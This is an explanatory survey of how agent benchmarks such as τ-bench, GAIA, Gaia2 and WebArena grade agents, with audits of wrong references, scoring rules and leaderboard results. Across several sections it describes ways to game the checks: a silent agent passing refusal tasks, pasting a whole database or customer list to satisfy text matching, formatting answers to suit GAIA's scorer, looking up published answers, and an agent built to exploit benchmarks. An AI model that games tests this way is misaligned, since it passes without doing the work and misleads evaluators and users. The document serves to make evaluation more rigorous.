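In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes the same comparison.

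Such a case arises in a retail task reproduced by Barres and colleagues. Ivan Hernandez wants to remove an air purifier from an order or, failing that, to cancel the whole order and get the refund on a gift card. If neither is possible, Ivan wants to keep the order. The policy lets an agent swap an item in a pending order for another version of the same product, but not remove it. Refunds for cancelled orders go back to the original payment method. So unless Ivan paid with a gift card, a good agent would explain the rules and change nothing. An agent that ignored Ivan would leave the database in the same state, and it would pass unless the task also required some text in the replies.

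The comparison with GPT-4o is less serious than it sounds, because the silent agent passed only tasks where nothing should change. It passed 19 of these and failed the other 31 of the 50 airline tasks, while GPT-4o's passes could come from either group. The refusal tasks are still useful, since an agent that complies too readily might cancel a ticket it isn't allowed to cancel. But a pass on one of them doesn't show that the agent looked up the ticket, understood the rule or told the customer anything. Reporting the two groups separately would make the scores much easier to interpret.

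Zhu and colleagues found a smaller loophole in the text check. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required text is copied word for word from the database. An agent could pass these by pasting the entire database into a message. Together, the two loopholes affect 40% of the airline tasks.

The second version of the benchmark added types of check that could catch a silent agent. One is a natural-language assertion about the conversation, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. The designers choose which checks to use for each task, so a silent agent may still pass tasks that don't use the new ones. Sierra's March 2026 *𝜏³-Bench* announcement describes repairs to incorrect expected actions and ambiguous tasks, as well as tighter evaluation criteria, but doesn't mention the do-nothing result.

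### Wrong references and a second look at the scores

Most of those repairs address a different problem: many of the reference answers were wrong. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. They estimate that errors capped scores at roughly 70% for airline and 92% for retail.

In one retail task, the reference solution exchanges an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different version. In an airline task, the reference gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer didn't want to do. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

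Other references were correct but excluded other valid outcomes. One airline booking allows free checked bags, but the customer doesn't say how many to register. The original reference accepted only zero bags, while the corrected version also accepts three. Cuadron and colleagues report that the customer's instructions lack necessary detail in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. For example, a customer might be told to pay with "the credit card" when two are on file and the checker accepts only one.

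Errors in the answer key also affected the do-nothing agent's score. It passed at least three airline tasks because their references were wrongly left empty, even though the customer's request called for a cancellation, a change of flights or a new booking. By contrast, the agent passes the delayed-flight task only after the answer key is corrected, because the right outcome there is now no change.

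Some corrections don't affect the verdict. For example, one removes some flight searches and a calculation from a task's reference actions, but those steps never changed the database.

Cuadron and colleagues released the revised tasks as τ-Bench Verified and ran three models on both versions, averaging three runs each:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
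|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 ranked last of the three models on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. Part of its improvement may come from the clearer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer. But the change in ranking is hard to dismiss, and it means the original airline scores were a poor basis for choosing a model.

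Princeton University's leaderboard removes faulty tasks instead of rewriting them. Its page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in grading or specification. The best agent in *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which uses the other 26, has an accuracy of 83.1%. Each of those 26 tasks counts for almost four percentage points.

According to *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton also found that the worked examples in one agent's prompt included tasks from the test, so it withdrew that agent's results from the leaderboard in December 2025.

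### A customer who can also act

The second version, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025. In the original domains, the simulated customer can only talk, but someone who calls technical support usually has to do things too, such as restarting a phone or changing a setting. τ²-bench therefore adds a telecom domain in which the customer has a simulated phone, with 15 functions for reading its state and 15 for changing it. The agent has its own functions for the company's records.

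In one task, John Smith's phone has shown "No Service" for hours because the benchmark has switched on airplane mode and dislodged the SIM card. The agent can't see or touch the phone, so it has to ask him. In a sample run, John checks the network status and reports that airplane mode is on. He turns it off at the agent's request, but there is still no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card and has him take it out and put it back, and the signal returns.

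A program builds these tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with functions that cause it, functions that fix it, and assertions that test whether it is gone. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 combinations and selected 114. The program also checks that each task remains unsolved until every fix has been applied, so an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

For telecom, Barres and colleagues judge success only by the assertions. In John's case, the checker tests whether the phone is connected. This is more forgiving than comparing whole databases, because an agent that also had John change an unrelated setting could still pass. Inspect Evals, which has its own version of the benchmark, describes a stricter telecom rule that also requires the agent to make certain function calls. Two telecom scores may therefore be based on slightly different rules.

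In the original experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 passed 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks. Barres and colleagues then removed the customer and let the agent operate the phone itself. Adding the customer back lowered pass^1 by 18 points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 points for o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Much of the difficulty therefore came from guiding another person through the repair. Long repairs were hard in either set-up, and with a customer, scores fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

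Newer models soon overcame this. Inspect Evals reports that GPT-5 scored 95.8% on telecom, 81.6% on retail and 62.5% on airline on the official leaderboard. Inspect Evals' own run gave 93.9%, 82.5% and 58.0%. The two sets of results agree well. The largest gap is on airline, where the score has a standard error of seven points because there are only 50 tasks. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page now marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

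Airline had become the hardest of the three domains for GPT-5, even though it was one of the older ones. Wrong reference solutions probably explain much of this. Barres and colleagues had reviewed the retail and airline tasks by running each one, reading the conversation and refining the instructions, but Cuadron and colleagues write that the errors they found were still present in τ²-bench. Sierra later adopted many fixes from Amazon's audit, which supports that account.

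### When the customer makes the mistake

A simulated customer can also cause a run to fail by omitting a condition, asking for something its instructions rule out, or agreeing to a change it was supposed to reject. If the agent does what the customer asked, it fails because the reference still reflects the original goal.

Barres and colleagues measured how often the simulated customer made errors. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and two annotators reviewed each conversation for places where the customer broke its instructions, misused its functions or said something unnatural. They classed an error as critical if it made the task impossible to complete.

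| Domain | Conversations with a customer error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

Most errors were harmless, but the critical ones limit what even a perfect agent can score. If critical errors independently spoil 13% of airline conversations, a flawless agent would pass 87% of single attempts but would pass all four of four attempts only about 57% of the time (0.87⁴). Some of the inconsistency that pass^k measures may therefore come from the customer rather than the agent.

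Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone. A telecom customer who has to report the signal strength can read it from the phone, while an airline customer has only written instructions. The telecom sample had only 50 conversations, so the 6% rate represents three conversations. GPT-4.1 played the customer, and another model might make fewer or different mistakes.

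Testers use different models to simulate the customer. Cuadron and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 and stopped each run after 30 turns, and GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the airline tasks. Inspect Evals used GPT-4.1 with no limit on messages, and GPT-5 scored 58.0%. The tasks had also changed between the two versions, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. Reports of τ-bench scores need to describe the simulated customer as well as the agent.

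### The third version and current scores

Sierra released τ³-bench on 18 March 2026. It includes more than 75 task fixes, according to EvalScope's *τ³-bench* documentation, and adds a banking domain and a test of spoken conversation.

In the older domains, the agent gets the whole policy in its prompt, but in the 97 banking tasks it has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents, which total about 195,000 tokens. Some documents describe functions that aren't in the agent's initial list. To handle a disputed payment, an agent might need to find the right procedure, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit. The checker again checks whether the agent made the correct changes to the database.

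At release, the best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, passed about 25% of these tasks. When Sierra supplied exactly the documents needed, the pass rate rose only to about 40%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. By May 2026, the best score without that help had reached 37.4%, according to the *news* page of Barres's personal website.

The voice tests add accents, background noise, poor connections and interruptions. At release, text agents passed about 54% of tasks without extended reasoning and about 85% with it. Voice agents passed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions. Many failures began when the agent misheard a name or an email address and could not identify the caller. In a database comparison, such a run looks the same as one where the agent heard everything correctly but never made the change.

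The newest results on the corrected airline tasks come from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different model providers. Steel.dev, a registry of benchmark scores, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 79.3% in a single run through Anthropic's own service. The same model scored 76.7% through Google's cloud and 74.7% through Microsoft's. The largest gap is about two of the 50 tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

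If these are the tasks that Cuadron and colleagues corrected, Fable 5.1 did no better than GPT-5 had done in 2025, at 78.9%. The set-ups may differ, so this is not a fair comparison of the two models. But Fable 5.1 is much newer, and the similar scores suggest that some of the remaining failures come from the simulated customer, the references or the harness.

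## GAIA: one short answer to a question that needs many steps

GAIA (General AI Assistants) gives an agent a question and grades only the short answer it returns. It doesn't compare databases or simulate a customer. Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and the open-source agent project AutoGPT released it in November 2023.

For *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) chose questions that are easy to understand but tedious to answer. They compare these questions to "proof of work" in computing, where a calculation takes a lot of effort to do and very little to check. At the time, many other test designers were writing questions that were increasingly hard for people, in fields such as law and chemistry.

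For example, one question asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori* in early 2018, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. The person who wrote the question needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, but checking a response only requires comparing it with the correct number, 90.

Some questions come with a file, such as a photo, a spreadsheet or an audio clip. The agent may need to search, click, read files or run code, but it never has to post a comment or book anything, so there is no final state to inspect.

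### Writing questions with only one answer

GAIA has 466 questions in three levels:

| Level | Questions | Rough definition | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | At most one tool and five steps | 6.8 minutes |
| 2 | 245 | Several tools and about five to ten steps | 10.5 minutes |
| 3 | 75 | Any number of tools and steps | 17.7 minutes |

The question writers supplied the step counts, and the step limits for each level are not strict. For example, the clinical-trial question is in level 1 despite its eight steps.

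The researchers wrote a first set of questions themselves and then paid annotators to write more. The annotators had to start from a source that was likely to last, such as Wikipedia, and combine several sources for the harder levels. Each answer had to be a number or a few words, stay the same over time, and not appear anywhere online in plain text.

The hardest part was making sure that each question had only one correct answer. For instance, a question might cite a web page without saying which version, and the page might since have changed. Two new annotators therefore answered each of the 623 draft questions independently. A draft was valid if both agreed with its author, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. Overall, 68% of the drafts were valid as first written, but only 47% of those in level 3 were. The team repaired or dropped the rest. Writing and validating one question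 took about two hours of annotators' time.

GAIA's human score of 92% comes from the same exercise and is the share of valid questions' answers that the new annotators got right. It somewhat overstates human accuracy, because drafts that both annotators seemed to get wrong were not counted as valid and were therefore excluded. Each valid question had at most one wrong answer out of two, so an 8% error rate means that one annotator was wrong on about 16% of the valid questions. The annotators all worked in the US and had university degrees, though the questions rarely need expert knowledge.

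Mialon and colleagues published all the questions but kept back the answers to 300 of them for a leaderboard.

### How the scoring function compares answers

Under GAIA's recommended prompt, the model should end its response with "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. Unless the question specifies otherwise, numbers should have no commas or units, and text should have no articles or abbreviations.

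Hugging Face publishes the scoring code. It uses the form of the reference answer to choose one of three comparisons:

1. If the reference is a number, the code removes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer and converts it to a number. The two numbers must be exactly equal.
2. If the reference contains a comma or semicolon, the code treats it as a list. It splits both answers at every comma and semicolon, and the two lists must have the same number of parts. It then compares the parts in order, using rule 1 for numbers. For text, it ignores spaces and capital letters but keeps punctuation.
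3. Any other reference is plain text. The code removes spaces and punctuation, ignores capital letters, and requires an exact match.

One question asks for a restaurant chain's food sales, and the reference is 89706.00. The answer "$89,706" passes, but "89706 dollars" fails because the code can't convert the word "dollars" to a number. Another question asks for a percentage with a plus or minus sign, and the reference is +4.6. An agent that leaves out the sign still passes, since 4.6 and +4.6 are the same number. Where the reference is "Saint Petersburg", the code accepts "saint-petersburg" but rejects "St. Petersburg" and "Saint Petersburg, Russia".

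A level 3 question illustrates the list rule. It starts from a photo that NASA featured on 21 January 2006, in which one of two astronauts looks much smaller than the other. The agent has to identify the smaller astronaut, find his NASA astronaut group, and work out which member of that group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, leaving out anyone who never flew. The answer should be the last name, a semicolon and the number of minutes, with commas as thousands separators. The reference answer is "White; 5876".

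| Agent's answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White; 5876 | Pass | Both parts match |
| white, 5876 | Pass | A comma separates parts just as a semicolon does, and capitals don't matter |
| Ed White; 5876 | Fail | The first part contains an extra name |
| White; 5876 minutes | Fail | The second part doesn't convert to a number |
| 5876; White | Fail | The parts are in the wrong order |
| White; 5877 | Fail | There is no margin for rounding |
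| White; 5,876 | Fail | The code splits the number at its comma and finds three parts instead of two |

The question asks for the last answer, yet an agent fails if it follows the formatting instruction and passes if it ignores it. This false negative occurs in one of the three sample questions at the front of the paper.

The fault probably affects few questions, because it occurs only when a list contains a number of 1,000 or more. A number on its own can safely include commas, since rule 1 removes them. But a developer who has studied the code and the public questions can tell an agent to leave the commas out, which would raise the agent's score without making it better at research.

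### A guess, a memory and a search

An agent gets the same mark for answering "White; 5876" whether it did the research, remembered the fact from its training data or made a very lucky guess. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA doesn't evaluate the steps leading to an answer. Several routes can be correct, and they saw no simple way to grade them. Including the agent's reasoning in a leaderboard entry is optional.

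The GAIA paper also notes that a model may have memorised evidence that another system would look up. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 answered some questions without web access even though the annotators had needed a browser, mostly because it remembered facts needed for the intermediate steps. This may not matter to a user who only wants the right answer, but it means the score partly measures the model's memory rather than its ability to search.

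Guessing is a smaller problem because most answers are too specific to get right by chance. Exceptions include a puzzle that asks for the two colours on the missing piece of a Rubik's cube. A cube has 12 two-coloured pieces, so a random guess has a one in twelve chance of being correct.

GAIA also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. When GPT-4 had no browser and was asked in which city some museum specimens ended up, it replied that it was unable to say and got zero, the same score as for naming the wrong city. An agent should therefore always answer to maximize its score, although many users would prefer it to admit when it doesn't know.

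### From 15% to 93%

In 2023, GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for browsing, calculation and reading files) scored 15%. The setup favoured GPT-4, because the researchers picked suitable plugins by hand for each question. The table compares the early results with the top entry on the official GAIA test leaderboard, dated 3 June 2026.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First page of search-engine results | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
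| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| AutoGPT, running GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Human annotators | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai Research Lab v22 (2026) | 97.9% | 91.8% | 87.8% |

Most of the rise happened in less than two years. Trase, a company that builds agents, led the leaderboard in September 2024 with 35.55%. In February 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67.36% on the public questions with one attempt at each. By April 2026, the best test score was 92.36%, according to Steel.dev.

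The June entry scored 93.36% overall. The company's own post, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), puts this at 281 of 301 test questions. (The post gives a slightly higher level 3 score than the leaderboard, but the difference is only one question.)

This is about as good as the human annotators. Mialon and colleagues concede that some ambiguities probably survived their validation, but an agent has now matched the reference answers to 281 test questions, so at most 20 (just under 7%) are impossible to match. Some of the 281 could still be wrong, if the agent made the same mistake as the annotators.

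Most of the leading entries combine several models, so their scores can't be credited to any one model. The June system uses GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and two smaller models, one of which assigns work to the others. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both date from August 2025.

The exact order at the top means little. The ten best scores in Steel.dev's April list are within three percentage points, or nine questions, of each other. The GAIA team says that its leaderboard reports only the best run, whereas its paper gives averages where possible. If an agent had a 90% chance of answering each of the 301 questions correctly, its score would typically vary by about 1.7 points from run to run, and the best of five runs would be about two points above its average. Real agents probably vary less, because they get some questions right every time, but the variation could still move an entry several places.

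### The same model in two harnesses

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the Princeton project that also runs the cleaned-up τ-bench leaderboard, shows more clearly how individual models perform. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000 in total. HAL records the cost and accuracy of each run and tests some models in more than one harness.

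HAL runs GAIA's public questions with two harnesses. The HAL Generalist Agent has general-purpose tools and prompts that also work for other benchmarks, while Open Deep Research is built for web research. The table combines results from Princeton University's *HAL* front page and its *GAIA Benchmark* and *HF Open Deep Research* pages. "High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

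| Model | Generalist Agent | Cost | Open Deep Research | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | $178 | 30.9% | $452 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (high) | 68.5% | $562 | 25.5% | $1,474 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (high) | 64.2% | $122 | 35.8% | $114 |
| o4-mini (low) | 58.2% | $73 | 47.9% | $81 |
| o4-mini (high) | 54.5% | $59 | 55.8% | $185 |

Princeton University's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* page shows the largest contrast between harnesses. The model answered 123 of 165 questions correctly in one harness and 51 in the other. The second harness also cost two and a half times as much to run, so each correct answer cost about $8.86, compared with about $1.45 in the first.

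The choice of harness can also reverse a comparison between models. Claude Opus 4.1 scores higher than OpenAI's small model o4-mini with the Generalist Agent harness, but far lower with Open Deep Research.

The general harness did surprisingly well, given that Kapoor and colleagues found that harnesses built for the task usually beat it on two other benchmarks. They also warn that harnesses can fail silently and make a model look worse than it is. Something similar may have happened to some of the Claude models in Open Deep Research, though the harness didn't handicap them all equally, since Claude Opus 4 reached 57.6% there.

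More reasoning didn't reliably help either. In the Generalist Agent, o4-mini scored lower at high reasoning effort than at low, and Sonnet 4.5 fell from 74.5% to 70.9% when it reasoned more. These gaps could be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run and has a standard error of nearly four points. But across all of HAL's benchmarks, more reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

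Princeton's pages also list two different costs for DeepSeek R1's 24.85% result in Open Deep Research, $11.10 and $143.08, probably because the same run was calculated at two different token prices. HAL has since stopped adding new models, so it has no GAIA results for the models of 2026.

### Public answers and changing web pages

The answers to the GAIA questions that HAL uses are public, as BFCL's are, and an agent with web access can also look them up during the test. The GAIA team asks people not to repost the public set or train on it, and has closed the leaderboard for these questions because the results were "no longer informative".

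Agents sometimes find answers this way. On a different web benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases of an agent finding the reference answer online. HAL encrypts its published logs so that scrapers don't spread more answers.

In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) reports that an agent designed to exploit benchmark weaknesses scored about 98% on GAIA. That is higher than any genuine entry on the official leaderboard.

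Hiding the test set's answers prevents accidental leaks much better than it prevents deliberate cheating, because the questions are public and people can answer them. At the annotators' average speeds, about ten minutes per question, one person could answer all 301 in about 53 hours and get roughly 92% right.

The web also changes, so many questions give a date, such as "as of August 2023" in the astronaut question. A date makes the answer unambiguous, but the agent still needs to find the old information. That is easy on Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of its articles, but may be impossible on a site that overwrites its pages.

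Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay as web pages disappeared and answers leaked into training data, and they suggested replacing broken questions every year. GAIA still has 466 questions, 301 in the test set and 165 public, so the maintainers have apparently replaced any they removed.

The agents' tools change too. GPT-4 once worked out the colours of a parachute in the film *Goldfinger* by refining its web search. OpenAI then replaced the browsing plugin, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the result with the new one.

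### Gaia2: checking every change

Some of the same researchers have since built a successor that avoids the live web. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) write in *Gaia2* that exact matching suits search questions but is too inflexible about the form and content of answers, especially when the web keeps changing. Gaia2 instead gives the agent a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service, and 101 functions for using them.

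People wrote 800 of the 1,120 scenarios, and the other 320 are modified versions of some of those. Unlike the simulated services in BFCL and the databases in τ-bench, the phone keeps changing while the agent thinks. Messages arrive, appointments move, and a slow agent can miss a deadline.

In one example, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother. The agent sends her a chat message and reports back. The user then asks it to forward the password to the user's father as soon as it arrives. The agent starts looking in the chat app, but the mother replies by email. A good agent notices the email and forwards the password to the father.

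The annotators record the changes that a correct run has to make, which here are the message to the mother and the message to the father. The checker compares these with every action of the agent that changes something. It tests four things:

- The agent must use the right functions the right number of times. Details such as identifiers must match exactly, while an LLM judge assesses free text such as the wording of a message.
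- Actions that depend on each other must come in the right order. The agent can't forward a password before it has received one.
- Actions with a deadline must fall within a set time window.
- The agent must make all the required changes.

The agent can look things up as often as it likes, but under the rule about the number of actions, a correction counts as an extra action. An agent that sent the father the wrong password and then corrected itself would fail, much like the τ-bench agent that cancels one booking and makes another.

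Froger and colleagues tested the checker, which compares specific actions and uses an LLM judge only for free text, on 450 runs that people had already marked. It agreed with them 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. An LLM judge asked to assess the whole run agreed with people only 72% of the time, and nearly half of the runs it passed were failures.

The best two results on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* are from September 2025:

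| Part of the test | What it adds | GPT-5 (high) | Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Long series of changes | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Search | Long series of lookups | 79.6% | 60.6% |
| Ambiguity | Unclear or impossible requests | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptability | Events that change the task partway through | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Time | Deadlines | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Noise | Failing functions and irrelevant events | 35.4% | 31.2% |
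| Agent2Agent | Other agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 32.5% |
| Average | | 42.1% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 did best overall but failed every task with a deadline because its reasoning took too long. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting text generation time, its score on these tasks rose from zero to 34.4%. The tasks remain difficult partly because the harness carries out one action at a time, while some of them require several actions at nearly the same moment.

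The newest leaderboard entry is from 30 September 2025, and submitters report their own scores. The 42.1% therefore reflects what 2025 models could do in one simple harness. Newer models would probably do considerably better, given how quickly scores rose on the original GAIA.

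## WebArena: checking answers, addresses and page contents on copied websites

In WebArena, an agent uses a browser on several working websites to find information, open a particular page or make a change. Some tasks end in a short answer, as GAIA's do. For others, the checker must inspect the websites themselves, which is possible because testers run their own copies. Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released the benchmark in 2023.

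### The copied sites

Zhou and colleagues chose which sites to copy by reviewing about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. They identified four main kinds: online shops, discussion forums, platforms for developing software, and content management systems, where a shop's owner edits products and reads sales reports. They built one of each from open-source software and added a map.

| Site | Software | Contents |
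|---|---|---|
| Shop | Adobe Magento | About 90,000 products in more than 300 categories |
| Forum | Postmill, similar to Reddit | 95 forums, 127,390 posts and 661,781 users |
| Code hosting | GitLab | 300 projects and more than 1,000 accounts |
| Shop administration | Magento's admin portal | Magento's own sample data |
| Map | OpenStreetMap | The northeastern United States |

The agent can also use an offline copy of Wikipedia from May 2023, some user manuals, a calculator and a notepad.

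On each site, the harness logs the agent in as a particular user. The shop's customer, for example, has placed more than 35 orders in two years, and the shop's owner has permission to change everything. This allows tasks like "When was the last time I bought shampoo", which an agent can answer only by looking through the order history.

### 812 tasks from 241 templates

Zhou and colleagues wrote the tasks as templates with blanks. One template is "create a {{site1}} account identical to my {{site2}} one", and filling in the names of two sites gives a task. The 241 templates produce 812 tasks of three types:

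- Information-seeking tasks ask for an answer in text, such as the date of the last shampoo order.
- Navigation tasks ask the agent to open a page, such as the ergonomic chair with the best rating.
- Content and configuration tasks ask for a change, such as deleting a scammer's reviews.

Tasks from one template can differ a lot in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" means making a personal copy of one software project, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" uses the same template but requires copying every Facebook project. In an analysis of 61 templates, GPT-4 completed every variation for only four of them.

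### What the checker compares

For information-seeking tasks, the checker compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer in one of three ways:

- `exact_match` requires the two texts to be identical.
- `must_include` requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer.
- `fuzzy_match` asks an LLM judge whether the two mean the same thing.

In the phone-number task, for example, the agent has to find the name and email address of the customer whose number is 8015551212. It can search for the number in the customer list of the shop's admin portal. The checker then runs `must_include` twice, once for "Sean Miller" and once for "sean@gmail.com". The answer can be a full sentence, but it must contain both strings, so an answer with only the name fails.

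In one task graded by the judge, the agent must compare the walking and driving times between two places in Pittsburgh. The references are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min", so a simple text comparison would reject "2 hours 58 minutes". The original judge, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, was prompted to help a teacher grade a student's answer as correct, incorrect or partially correct. Only "correct" earns the point.

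For navigation tasks, the checker can compare web addresses. When the user asks for the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them, the final address must be GitLab's merge-request page with a filter for that user.

Tasks that change something need a locator to fetch the relevant content. In one task, the user wants to post a question on the forum about "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to choose a suitable forum, write the post and submit it. The locator gets the address of the latest post from the last state of the run, opens that page and extracts the text with a line of JavaScript. The checker then applies two tests:

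- The post's address must contain "/f/nyc", so the post has to be in the New York City forum.
- The text must contain "a car in NYC".

In that forum, the post "Do I need a car in NYC?" passes, but "Should I bring my car to New York?" fails, although most users would be happy with it. Under the same rule, "I am selling a car in NYC" passes even though it isn't a question.

The checker also checks only the content that the locator selects, so an agent can pass while making unwanted changes elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues list this as a weakness of WebArena's state checks. For example, WebArena's check of the new post would not detect that the agent had also deleted an old one, whereas τ-bench would, because it compares the whole database.

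### Impossible tasks and a one-sentence hint

WebArena's unachievable tasks ask for information or functions the site lacks, or for actions the user doesn't have permission to take. Their reference answer is "N/A". The percentages in Zhou and colleagues' results imply that there are 36 such tasks, or 4.4% of the total.

Zhou and colleagues originally included a hint in the prompt to answer "N/A" if a task seemed impossible. With this hint, GPT-4 called 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. They later removed it.

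| GPT-4's prompt | All tasks | Achievable tasks | Unachievable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 11.70% | 8.63% | 77.78% |
| Without the hint | 14.41% | 13.02% | 44.44% |

In numbers of tasks, removing the hint gained 34 achievable tasks and lost 12 unachievable ones. The total went from 95 to 117.

The 77.78% is weak evidence of good judgment, because GPT-4 also gave up on more than half of the achievable tasks. An agent that answered "N/A" to everything would score 100% on the unachievable ones. With the hint, 28 of GPT-4's 95 passes came from this small unachievable group, so almost a third of its score was for saying that a task couldn't be done.

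Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena, the same share as the unachievable tasks, because the LLM judge accepts an empty reply as equivalent to "N/A". This problem affects a much smaller share of tasks in WebArena than in τ-bench. An extra 4.4% would hardly matter for an agent that scores 70%, but it is almost a third of the best score in 2023, which was 14.41%.

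### How people scored 78.24%

Zhou and colleagues took one task from each of 170 templates and gave them to five computer science graduate students, with instructions much like the agents' prompt. The students completed 133 of the 170 tasks, or 78.24%, and took 110 seconds per task on average. They did slightly worse on information-seeking tasks (74.68%) than on the rest (81.32%), and they got all the unachievable tasks right.

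About half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving a job unfinished. One student, for example, gave a journey's distance instead of its travel time. The other failures were further from what the task required.

An agent could therefore score higher than the students' 78.24%. A more careful person could have avoided many of their mistakes. But the students knew what a merge request was, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an average user might not. Because the score comes from only 170 tasks, it has a standard error of about three percentage points.

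### Wrong answers that pass and right ones that fail

Text matching can pass bad answers and fail good ones. In the phone-number task, an agent could pass by pasting the entire customer list into its answer, much as a database dump passes some τ-bench tasks. "It is not Sean Miller, whose email is sean@gmail.com" would also pass, because `must_include` ignores the word "not". But "Miller, Sean (sean@gmail.com)" would fail, because it doesn't contain the exact text "Sean Miller".

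The more common kind of error depends partly on how often the benchmark uses each function. In *Surfer 2*, Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) count 176 tasks that use `must_include` and 45 that use `exact_match`. Zhou and colleagues report that 82 tasks need the judge.

The judge also makes mistakes. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 minutes for the drive, a total of 53 minutes, and the judge marked it correct.

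Zhou and colleagues had tested the judge, GPT-4, before relying on it. They checked 40 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 39. They also generated 1,800 examples with dates and durations in different formats, and it got all of them right. Testing formats was sensible because 49 of the 82 judged tasks have a date or a duration as the answer. But the route question required the judge to add up two parts of a journey and compare the sum with a reference. That is harder than recognising that "2:58" and "2h58min" are the same, and the generated examples didn't test it.

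Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's matching problems inflate agents' performance by 1.4–5.2%. This estimate covers only errors in the agents' favour, but the audits below found many that counted against them.

### When one task changes the next

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the software and all its data. To reset a site, the tester deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes from a few seconds to a minute. Zhou and colleagues note that many tasks only read information, so they don't need a reset.

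WebArena's task files don't show when the tester needs to reset the websites. The original format has a `require_reset` field, but it is set to "false" for every task, according to ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, which documents a later version of the benchmark. If the tester resets the sites only before the full run, any changes made during one task remain for the tasks that follow.

Suppose an early task has the agent buy shampoo, and a later one asks when the customer last bought some. The correct answer is now today's date, but the reference answer is still the old date. An agent that reads the order history correctly would fail, though it might pass if the later task ran first.

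Andreux and colleagues encountered this when they ran the benchmark, and write that leftovers from earlier runs can affect the outcomes of later tasks. They say this makes it impractical to run many tasks in parallel, which raises the cost of testing. Zhu and colleagues credit WebArena with clearing its data between runs, but that doesn't separate the tasks within a run. They also note that rate limits on sites such as the copied forum can block an agent, and that the checker doesn't handle this properly, so the agent fails because of the site's settings.

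The newer benchmark WebArena-Pro avoids the problem by running every task in isolation, as Kerboua and colleagues explain.

### WebArena Verified

ServiceNow, a business-software company, has released a repaired version of the benchmark. The company audited all 812 tasks, corrected references, clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced the checkers. It kept the original sites, with some fixes. The developers thank two of WebArena's creators for guidance.

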